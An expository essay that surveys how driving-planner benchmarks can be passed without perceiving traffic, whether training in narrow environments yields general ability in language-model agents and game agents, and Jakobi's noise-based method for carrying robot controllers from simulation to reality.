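Testing driving software on real roads is slow and dangerous, so researchers often use recordings of human drivers instead. The software receives the camera pictures and the car's speed from one moment in the recording, then plans the next few seconds. Its score depends on how far the plan is from what the human driver did. Researchers call this an *open-loop* test. The car never carries out the plan, so it always follows the human driver's path, and the other cars move as they did in the recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the software's actions change what happens next.

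For several years the usual open-loop test was nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a small neural network with no camera input. It received only 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Over three seconds, its planned paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's. VAD, a leading system that also used camera images, averaged 0.37 metres. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14 per cent compared with 0.19, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference was two or three cases out of 4,819. They also followed the common practice of taking the command from the recording. It was "left" if the driver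 was about to move more than two metres to the left, so the network's input included information about the path it had to predict.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions because a human driver had produced them. The network without cameras still came within 0.35 metres. They then fed VAD blank pictures. Its object detection score fell from 45.5 to 0, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original pictures and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

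One reason is that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is straight driving, and a plan to carry on at the same speed is off by only 0.83 metres on average. The other reason is that the recorded speed reflects what the human driver saw. A driver who sees a red light brakes, so the car's falling speed carries information about the light. Software that starts from the recorded speed can plan to keep braking without detecting the light. On the road, its speed would depend on its own earlier decisions, so if it had missed the light the car would still be going fast. An open-loop test also can't measure how errors build up or whether the software can recover from them, as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes.

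Li and colleagues did not argue for using simulation everywhere, because recordings contain real streets and real traffic, and they thought closed-loop simulators differed considerably from reality. They proposed adding a measure of how often the planned path crosses the kerb. The network without cameras planned such a path in 2.93 per cent of cases, compared with 2.47 for VAD and 1.59 for UniAD, both of which use cameras.

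Later tests were designed to close this loophole. NAVSIM, from 2024, leaves out the easiest scenes. It runs each plan forward for four seconds in a simple simulation and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. A network that is given only the car's own motion scores 66.4, while the best systems with cameras score about 94 and human drivers score 94.8, so the loophole appeared to be closed.

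In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored records of earlier drives past the same spot. These memories show the layout of the road and perhaps how busy it tends to be, but not who is on it now. The planner still kept much of its performance. The table compares its scores with cameras, with memories instead, and with neither.

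| Test | Cameras | Memories only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine with added vehicles | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

Making other cars react to the planner was not enough to fix this. They do so in the second version of NAVSIM, and the planner without cameras still scored within two points of the original. Closing the loop, so that the scene updates after every action, was not enough either. HUGSIM does this in drives that can last nearly a minute, but its scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes on which the car seldom has to interact with other road users.

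Cameras mattered most in tests built around other road users. Bench2Drive runs in a simulated city, on routes designed to require manoeuvres such as merging and giving way. The car starts from a standstill, so its initial speed gives the planner no information. The planner completed 9.5 per cent of routes (21 of 220) without a violation with memories alone, compared with 30.5 per cent with cameras. The network from Zhai and colleagues completed none. When RealEngine added vehicles to recorded scenes, the planner with memories did worse than the one with no information about its surroundings.

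Löwens and colleagues had to give their planner the car's exact position, which the official NAVSIM test doesn't provide, so nobody could enter the planner in the competition without changing it. A high score without cameras shows that a planner can do well on NAVSIM without detecting the traffic, but not that the leading systems ignore it.

Whether other agents react seems to matter in training too, as one would expect if training rewards only the behaviour the environment requires. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that, compared with open-loop training, training among vehicles that react cut collision rates by up to 27 per cent on nuScenes scenes and up to 79.5 per cent in dense traffic.

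### An easier test or a different one

The driving simulator nuPlan can test the same planners among replayed cars or among cars that react, which makes it useful for studying how leaving out those reactions affects scores. *MDG* (2025) lists the scores of several planners under both conditions. On one set of scenes, PDM-Closed went from 92.8 with replayed traffic to 92.1 with reacting traffic, Diffusion Planner from 89.9 to 82.8, GameFormer from 79.9 to 79.8, and a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model from 75.6 to 77.3. Replay raised Diffusion Planner's score much more than the others', but the four planners ranked in the same order with either kind of traffic, both on these scenes and on a second set. Diffusion Planner's lead over GameFormer shrank from ten points to three on the first set when traffic reacted, and from five to less than one on the second.

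The planner that gained may have had an advantage, because the reacting cars in nuPlan also follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) argues that such cars are too rigid and uncooperative at junctions, so adding reactions still left out how drivers cooperate. It replaces them with cars that learned from recorded traffic.

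Researchers also dispute whether open-loop scores rank systems correctly. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems that had taken both kinds of test. Among seven systems, distance from the human driver's path had no reliable relation to the closed-loop score on Bench2Drive. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest driving score. NAVSIM scores matched the Bench2Drive ranking much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 among eight systems, where 1 would mean the same order.

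The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, since Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. That is plausible in general. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through roadworks, makes the related point that replay can't show a trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. But Wang and colleagues also report that the scoring rules behind these figures count slow driving separately from the main score, so SafeDrive's drop needs another explanation as well.

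By contrast, *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes an entry in a closed-loop driving competition, holds that near-human NAVSIM scores reflect closed-loop ability only weakly. A correlation of 0.90 seems to contradict this, but it depends heavily on which eight systems are in the sample. All of them use sensors to see the traffic. The planner that drives from memory would rank above five of the eight on NAVSIM and below all of them on Bench2Drive. Adding it to the list lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.65. Adding DrivoR with its cameras, which scores higher than any of the eight on NAVSIM but below most of them on Bench2Drive, lowers it further, to 0.45. (Löwens and colleagues had to rebuild DrivoR for Bench2Drive, so it may be capable of more.)

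A few systems may therefore keep the same ranking only because none of them exploits the omission. Anyone who compared DQN with Sarsa and left out the Brute would have thought the Atari scores were sound. To find out whether leaving out doors makes the parcel test easier or turns it into a different test, a builder has to include a robot that never checks doorways and then run the test with some doors shut.

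## Whether training in narrow environments produces general ability

A delivery robot that trains among open doors learns to depend on them. If its engineers add shut doors, people and a working lift, and train a larger network for longer, the robot will get better at deliveries, but it may or may not get better at anything else. If general ability tends to emerge whenever a task is hard enough, a builder who wants a generally capable system can train it in almost any demanding environment. Otherwise, the builder has to find out which features of an environment produce general ability.

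### Easy paths and hard paths

Richard Ngo named two possibilities in 2020: the *easy paths hypothesis*, that training leads to general intelligence in many environments, and the *hard paths hypothesis*, that it does so in few, even among complicated environments made up of many separate tasks. If the hard paths hypothesis is true, a builder would need to include particular features, perhaps rival agents, realistic physics or human feedback, to keep systems from settling into narrow skills.

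The "path" is the series of small changes that training makes to a network's numerical settings, each in whatever direction reduces its errors on the task. The possible settings can be pictured as a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors and training moves downhill. Ngo asked how much lower the generally intelligent systems lie than the narrow ones, and whether the ground slopes towards them from the start. Training can get stuck in a hollow, where every small change increases errors. A robot with a fixed habit for every corridor might be in one. It would deliver more parcels if it could reason about buildings, but changing its habits gradually would make deliveries worse first. Training can therefore fail to produce general intelligence even in an environment that rewards it above everything else.

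Ngo's main evidence came from games. Researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to demand general intelligence, but each time they got a specialised system. He thought this was unsurprising, because training rewards a system only for the task at hand. Training on more tasks helps, but nobody can cover anything near the full range that a general intelligence should handle. Researchers also use *regularisation*, a family of methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Ngo expected these methods to be very helpful, but he doubted that anyone knew whether they could make a system generalise as far as people do when they do mathematics, which they didn't evolve to do.

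He also warned that anyone who believes they have found a set of tasks that would force general intelligence to develop should ask how their position differs from that of earlier researchers, who believed the same about their own tasks.

### The example of human beings

One environment did produce general intelligence without a designer, and human beings are the result. That looks like strong evidence for easy paths. Ngo replied that observers would see a sufficient environment behind them whatever the odds had been. Suppose half of all planets with animal life eventually produce a generally intelligent species, or suppose only one in a million does. In either case, everybody who asks the question lives on a planet where it happened, so the observation can't tell them which supposition is true. The human case proves that a sufficient environment can exist, but not that such environments are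 common. (Some philosophers would disagree. They hold that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, and on that view the human case does support easy paths.)

Ngo thought the ancestral environment had many unusual features, and if he is right, human evolution is weaker evidence that narrow training produces general ability. He listed large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, the benefits of teaching and of catching people who break norms, nimble fingers, and a flexible voice. If humans became generally intelligent only because all of these came together, a developer would struggle to reproduce them, especially as the list is surely incomplete.

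Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which another animal species gets as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy. Its body stays the same, and only its brain evolves for a hundred million years or so. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should end up able to do science. Ngo expected that most would not, because solitary animals have little use for language, many species can't handle complex tools, and some would soon exploit other animals so well that they gained nothing from further intelligence. Nobody can run this experiment, so his answer is a guess. He also conceded that the same selection effect could distort it, because animals share ancestors. If some inherited trait such as sexual selection pushes brains towards generality, the other species would have it too, but an artificial training environment would lack it unless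 someone added it.

Unlike evolution, AI researchers can design an environment to make general intelligence easier to develop. Ngo accepted this but thought that some useful features of such an environment would be hard to build. Animals may need flexible limbs before they benefit from general tool use, and even the best video games of the time were far from simulating such flexible interaction with objects.

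### Text as an environment

One critic denied that environments were holding AI back, arguing that the lack of a good simulator had not stopped anyone from mastering Go and that AI systems still played some Atari games badly. Ngo answered that researchers might have made faster progress with better environments, and that he was mainly concerned with the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to do with 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

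A stronger objection was that an AI system can skip the evolution of language. Language was hard to evolve because speaking and listening are each useless without the other, but an AI system can learn from text that people have already written. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had picked up a wide range of human concepts by learning to predict the next word. The critic thought its remaining weaknesses came from its architecture, not its environment.

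Ngo suspected that GPT-3 couldn't reason. If so, he thought, its skill with language was the same type of evidence as Deep Blue's skill at chess, though significantly weaker. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had shared Ngo's view of environments, wrote that GPT-3 showed quite a lot of generality. Shah now thought it more likely that a suitable environment would not be very hard to design. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

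The doubt about reasoning now looks weaker, since current language models can work through competition mathematics step by step. But developers also train these models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, so their success doesn't prove that predicting text would have been enough. It also doesn't show that narrow environments are sufficient, because the text these models learn from is broad. Internet text leaves out many details, such as the weight of a door and the feel of its handle, but it includes people's remarks about nearly everything and so covers far more things than any simulated building.

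### What a simulated evolution would need

If nobody knows which features matter, a builder might include all of them and rerun evolution. In a report on when transformative AI might arrive, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation animal nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution. She used the estimate as one of several reference points and gave it a weight of 10 per cent. Animals have had nervous systems for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She put the number of animals alive at any time at about 10²¹, most of them tiny worms whose nervous systems perform perhaps 10,000 arithmetic operations per second. Together they perform about 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ over the whole period.

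A critic on a discussion forum pointed out that this counts the computation needed to simulate brains but not the world they lived in. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Nobody knows how detailed a simulated world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it. A computer that runs the video game Minecraft well can do about 500 billion operations per second, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer intended only to model the atmosphere can do about 60 million billion.

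A defender of the estimate considered adding 4 × 10²⁴ operations per second to simulate the environment, which is less than half of what the brains require. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each 10-metre by 10-metre square would get nearly 10¹² operations per second, about what a good graphics card delivers. The defender thought that this would probably be enough for very detailed physics. If the same computation were divided among the worms instead, each would get a few thousand operations per second to simulate everything it touches and senses. Giving every worm even a modest graphics card would multiply the added computation by about ten million.

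The calculation treats the squares as separate, but water, air and animals cross between them, and the whole world has to stay consistent. Creatures that interact are also hard to divide among many computers. On the other hand, a designer could use a smaller planet, spend little compute on empty regions, and test for the wanted behaviour more cleanly than natural selection did. Cotra thought that running the learner would probably take more compute than running its surroundings, even in a rich simulated world. She also thought that some very abstract mathematical environments might take little compute and still be rich enough to support extremely intelligent systems.

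The computation needed therefore depends mostly on what the builder can leave out. One participant in a related discussion would leave out nearly everything beyond the Earth, apart from a few influences such as slow changes in temperature, but could only guess what to leave out of the Earth itself. The test for omissions in the parcel building doesn't help, because it starts from a list of tasks, while the goal here is general intelligence, and nobody knows which parts of the world that depended on. If group hunting mattered, the simulation needs prey that are worth hunting in groups. A formula for soil could replace all 10²¹ worms if they mattered only because they keep soil fertile.

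Another participant thought that delayed consequences would be the hardest part of the real world to replace. A designer can give an animal a series of short tests, but the animal could probably learn tricks for passing them. In the real world, mistakes can also have bad consequences years or decades later, and imitating that takes a lot of computation however coarse the physics.

### One small model in four text worlds

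Researchers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a model in one environment and see what happens to its performance in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used four environments that describe each situation in words:

- WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find a product that fits a request
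- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck
- ALFWorld, a simulated household with commands such as "open fridge"
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with similar commands but longer and harder tasks

At first the model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues made a warmed-up version by training it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and recordings of a model's attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained this version by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. The table gives its percentage success rates in the other three environments.

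| Trained in | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | – |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Every score outside the training environment fell. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version that had practised only briefly in WebShop, and four of its six scores elsewhere fell too. They mostly use "better generalisation" to mean a smaller drop in scores. Training in one narrow environment cost the model some of the general ability it already had, as the hard paths hypothesis would predict, at least for a model of this size.

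The size of the loss depended on the environment, and Liu and colleagues found that two properties matched the ranking more closely than realism did. One was how much information the model had to take in at each step, which they measured by the length of the description. The other was how much planning a task required, which they estimated from the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failure as 50 steps. Realism doesn't explain the differences, since ALFWorld imitates a household and came last, while Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and came second. Even in SciWorld, whose tasks resemble ALFWorld's, the model trained on Sokoban did better than the one trained in ALFWorld.

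| Environment | Characters per description | Steps per attempt | Rank by performance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Liu and colleagues chose the two properties after seeing the ranking, and with only four environments, many other properties would fit it equally well. Attempts in ALFWorld were just two steps shorter than those in Sokoban. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

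Another possible explanation is simpler: a model forgets more the more it learns. ALFWorld produced both the largest gain in its own environment and the largest loss elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training for longer on Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points, about as large as ALFWorld's gain in its own environment. The average loss elsewhere rose to 4.7 points, still less than ALFWorld's 6.7. But the model's score in SciWorld dropped to 9.7 per cent, about the same as the 10.0 per cent after training in ALFWorld, so Sokoban's earlier advantage there had disappeared.

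### Adding irrelevant detail

Liu and colleagues then changed one of the two properties directly. In half of the practice attempts, they added irrelevant remarks, for example that the wall was blue or that a monitor was showing a page from an online shop. The tasks, commands and rewards stayed the same. The next table shows average success rates outside the training environment.

| Preparation of the model | Trained in | Before training | After plain training | After training with added detail |
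|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmed-up | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Warmed-up | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Warmed-up | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| Brief WebShop practice | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Brief WebShop practice | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Brief WebShop practice | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |

The added detail recovered part of the loss in all six cases, but never all of it. (For the model with brief WebShop practice, the paper reports relative improvements of 33 to 43 per cent, but its success rates imply 20 to 30.) This is better evidence than the ranking, because only one thing changed between the two kinds of training, but it doesn't show why the change helped. The extra remarks made the descriptions longer, but they also varied unpredictably, so the model may have benefited from learning to ignore details that change. Roboticists vary irrelevant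 features of their simulators for a similar reason.

Deliveries in the parcel building don't depend on wall colour, so the engineers would leave it out of the simulation. But a robot that trains without irrelevant features never has to learn which features are irrelevant. A simulation for training may therefore need more detail than one for testing the same task.

Two choices about the model also mattered. The models normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues switched this off, the briefly prepared model's success rate in ALFWorld after training there was slightly higher, at 77 per cent instead of 73, but its success rate in WebShop fell from 15.2 to 0.8 per cent. A tester who looked only at ALFWorld would have preferred this version and missed the drop in WebShop. The warm-up protected scores in the environments it covered, so that training on Sokoban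 cut the WebShop score by 11 per cent of its value instead of 56. But the warm-up did not include Sokoban, and after training in WebShop the warmed-up model lost 36 per cent of its Sokoban score, while the other model lost nothing.

### A second study with small gains

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar experiment and mostly found improvements. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The environments again included WebShop and ALFWorld, along with SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from the game Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid of rooms). The table shows changes in percentage points.

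| Trained in | Gain there, 3 billion | Change elsewhere, 3 billion | Gain there, 7 billion | Change elsewhere, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

Training raised scores in other environments by 3 to 4 points on average, compared with more than 40 points in the training environment. Some of this transfer came from learning to search better. After training on SearchQA, the larger model's WebShop score rose from 28.59 to 47.07. The untrained model tended to paste a customer's whole request into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. This skill is useful in both environments, but it is much narrower than general ability.

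The largest drop followed training in BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. The larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list and had lost some of its ability to plan ahead. If so, listing the actions is the same kind of omission as the open doors, because the model no longer has to find out what it can do. But the list can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model trained with the same list and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The smaller model's score fell in ALFWorld instead, from 13.19 to 4.50, while the larger model's rose slightly.

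TextCraft was the worst training environment for the smaller model and the best for the larger one. A ranking of environments may therefore hold only for the model that produced it, which is another reason to treat Liu and colleagues' ranking with caution. The two studies also found opposite effects of training in ALFWorld, which lowered WebShop scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments but raised them for both of Xi and colleagues' models. One likely reason is that Llama had already been trained in WebShop before the experiment, so it had WebShop skill to lose. Both studies used small models from 2024, and larger ones may behave differently.

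Training generalised well within a single environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. A builder who tests a system on held-out tasks from its training environment will therefore see strong generalisation, even if very little of it would carry over to other environments.

Training in several environments one after another also worked. A model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.50 in TextCraft, against 80.88 for a model trained only in TextCraft, and kept almost all of its WebShop score. Xi and colleagues found that training in all five environments in sequence produced final results about as good as training in them together. A developer can make a model broader by adding environments, but most of the gain comes in the environments used for training.

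### Practice in many games

DeepMind's first SIMA agent learned by imitating human players to follow typed instructions, such as "go to your ship", in several commercial video games and research environments. It saw only the screen and acted through a keyboard and mouse. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) compared SIMA with specialist agents, each trained in a single environment. SIMA did 67 per cent better on average, and it beat the specialist in each of the seven environments where they measured success.

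They also trained agents on all the environments but one and tested them on the one left out. In Goat Simulator 3, such an agent did about as well as a specialist agent trained only on that game. It was better at skills that many games require, such as walking down a hill or picking up an object of a given colour, while the specialist was better at actions specific to the game. The first SIMA was far from human level even in a game it had trained on. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for experienced players.

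SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. SIMA Team (2025) first trained a small version of Gemini on recordings of people playing, mixed with some of Gemini's original training material, then trained it further by reinforcement learning in the same environments. They tested it on two games kept out of this training, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024. In Minecraft, the first SIMA could manage only 2 of 50 kinds of task, digging up dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed at least some attempts at 26.

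People who had never played these games succeeded at their first attempt on 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team judges that SIMA 2 is approaching this level but warns against comparing the figures too directly. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. People also learned a game's rules within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners.

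Where this ability came from matters for Ngo's question. Gemini without any training in games succeeded on only 3.2 per cent of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger version on 7.0 per cent, so knowledge from text and pictures was not enough. The first SIMA had practised in games and had some general knowledge, since it used vision models already trained on other images and videos, but it had learned language only from the labels on its recordings. SIMA 2 combines practice in games with Gemini's much broader knowledge and did far better, although it also differs from its predecessor in other ways, including the reinforcement learning. Minecraft was only partly unfamiliar, because there is so much writing about it on the internet. ASKA is a better test in this respect, but like several of the training games, it involves gathering, crafting, building and fighting.

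SIMA Team also ran less formal trials in less familiar environments. Following a person's instructions, SIMA 2 played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player clears slime with a suction device. It worked out which button to hold down from the on-screen text. It could also walk to named places in photorealistic scenes generated by another AI model. These trials show that some navigation and tool use carried over to very different surroundings, but they don't provide a success rate.

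The training made SIMA 2 worse than the Gemini model it started from on three tests unrelated to games. The table shows how much its scores fell.

| Test | After imitating players | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

SIMA Team call this a minor regression, but a fifth of the science score is a fair amount to lose, especially as the training mixture included material meant to prevent such losses. In the text worlds, too, practice in one environment weakened skills that the environment didn't use.

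For the parcel robot, the engineers could start with a general model and measure what it can do before it enters the simulated building. If it can already open unfamiliar doors, that ability came from its earlier training. They should then repeat the test after the robot has practised among open doors, because it may have lost the ability.

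## Simulating physical surroundings

Engineers who decide that a parcel robot must practise with doors can't copy a real door exactly. Their program also has to give the door a colour and a thickness, even if the engineers don't care about either, and the robot can learn to depend on any of these details.

In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, at the University of Sussex, worked out a way to make a controller (the program that drives a robot, and so its policy) carry over from a crude simulation to a real robot without making the simulation more accurate. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a controller will carry over if it relies only on features that the simulation shares with the real world and tolerates the errors in how the simulation models them.

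### Jakobi's method

Jakobi produced his controllers by artificial evolution. A computer starts with a population of random neural networks, gives each one a score averaged over several simulated trials, and breeds new networks from the best, with random changes. A network gets a high average only if it succeeds in nearly every trial, and Jakobi's method takes advantage of this. It has four steps:

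1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the behaviour, and write a simple model of it.
2. Find the *implementation aspects*, the features of the simulation that have no counterpart in reality but that a controller could come to rely on.
3. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so widely that no controller that uses it can succeed reliably.
4. Vary the base set from trial to trial as well, but only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

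Finding the implementation aspects is the hardest part, because programmers add most of them without noticing. Suppose a real sensor gives some reading between 0 and 13 when it points at a wall. The range is a fact about the world, but the program has to return a particular number each time. If it always returns 7, a controller may learn to recognise walls by that number. Under Jakobi's method, the program changes how it picks numbers from trial to trial, so a controller can rely only on the range.

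Programmers can also add implementation aspects deliberately, to save work. If part of a building is hard to model, they can make the simulated sensor readings there vary arbitrarily between trials, so that controllers have to rely on the rest. Jakobi warned that programmers who do this too much may leave too little for any controller to succeed with. Too much variation has the same effect. If a simulation is too crude, training therefore usually fails, and the programmers notice at once. Missing an implementation aspect is more dangerous because the robot fails only after training has succeeded.

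### Why the variation must come between trials

A 1995 experiment shows that adding plenty of random noise to every sensor, though simpler, can go wrong. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. They evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp, with three levels of noise: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. They ran the evolution five times for each combination and loaded the resulting controllers onto the real robot. Then they marked each controller out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The table gives the average marks.

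| Noise in the simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Driving to the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective, and each average covers only five controllers, but two cases show how the wrong amount of noise can cause a failure. In the simulation without noise, one controller learned to circle the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it strayed from its circuit, and it hit objects because the controller was blind on one side.

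One of the controllers that evolved with double noise had the opposite problem. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received slightly too little light to turn the wheels. In the simulation, the heavy noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough to move the robot forward. The real robot had too little noise for this. It jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

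The noise changed from moment to moment, but its level was the same in every trial, so the controller could rely on it. Jakobi concluded that the level itself should change between trials. A controller that needs heavy noise then fails in the quiet trials, and evolution discards it. (Sticky actions in the Atari games leave a similar opening, because the chance of a repeated move never changes and a program could tune itself to it.)

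### A maze made of two corridors

Jakobi tried the method on a task that requires memory. A Khepera robot drives up the stem of a T-shaped maze and passes a light on its left or right. At the junction, it has to turn towards the side where the light was.

His simulation replaced the T-shaped maze with two separate straight corridors. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so almost everywhere in the maze the robot senses what it would in an endless straight corridor. The simulated robot drove along the first corridor for a set distance. The program then moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall, as if it had just reached the junction. The base set consisted of how the robot moves in response to its motors, how the infrared sensors respond to the walls of a straight corridor, and how the light sensors respond to bright and ordinary light.

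The whole simulation took only about 300 lines of code and ignored momentum. One look-up table of 72 numbers gave the robot's movement along and across the corridor for 36 headings, and another of 80 numbers gave a rough distance to the wall from each of the eight sensors at ten angles.

The simulation differed from a real maze mainly at the junction, where it had a solid wall behind the robot instead of the corridor the robot had just left. Jakobi therefore treated the readings from that wall as an implementation aspect. He made them high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so a reliable controller had to use only the wall in front and the open space on either side. The next table lists most of the other features he varied.

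| Feature | Range across trials | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor width | 13 to 23 cm | Stop controllers relying on one value |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | Stop controllers relying on one value |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm | Stop controllers relying on one value |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees off straight | Stop controllers relying on one value |
| Error in wheel speed | Up to 1 cm per second either way | Make controllers tolerate a poor model |
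| Distance at which infrared sensors stop responding | About 7 to 10 cm | Make controllers tolerate a poor model |

Each new network went through ten trials of 15 simulated seconds, and the program retested both of the network's parents in the same way. With 100 new networks in a generation and about 1,000 generations, the trials add up to 45 million simulated seconds, which would take more than 17 months on a real robot but took about four hours on the computer.

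Jakobi then loaded a typical network onto a real Khepera and ran 60 trials, 20 in each of three mazes with corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide. The robot turned the right way every time. The 11-centimetre corridor was narrower than any in the simulation, so the controller coped with conditions slightly outside its training. These results show that a simulation can leave out nearly everything about a maze, including its shape, and still produce a robot that finds its way through a real one. The controller could still fail occasionally, since one that fails on average once in 20 trials has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 60 times in a row.

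### A harder task with a camera

Some of Jakobi's colleagues had evolved controllers on a real robot, without simulation. Their robot was a camera and mirror that hung from a frame and moved around an arena as if on wheels. It had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and avoid the white square beside it. After about 36 hours of evolution, the best controllers succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. They failed if someone opened the laboratory's blinds during the day, and failed completely when the researchers hung overhead lamps that flashed at different rates.

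Jakobi simulated the same task without modelling the lamps. Even under the flashing lights, the camera almost always gave the black wall a brightness between 0 and 13 and the white shapes a brightness of 14 or 15, so his program picked values from those ranges. He varied how it picked them from trial to trial, so the values might stay constant, change over time, or change when the robot turned. The floor and ceiling could have any brightness from 0 to 15, so no reliable controller could use them.

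The controller he tested on the real robot, under the flashing lamps, reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened during maintenance, when Jakobi's body blocked the light. The result doesn't test the simulation alone, because he had also replaced his colleagues' type of network after it repeatedly failed to evolve in the simulation. But the failures of the earlier controllers show that real surroundings can have omissions too. The lighting in the arena hardly changed while those controllers were evolving, so they could depend on it, much as the parcel robot depends on open doors.

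### What the robot learns to ignore

Jakobi's method makes a controller ignore everything outside the base set. This suits a company that wants parcels delivered in one building, if its engineers chose the base set well, but not a test of general ability, where a system should be able to use things nobody planned for.

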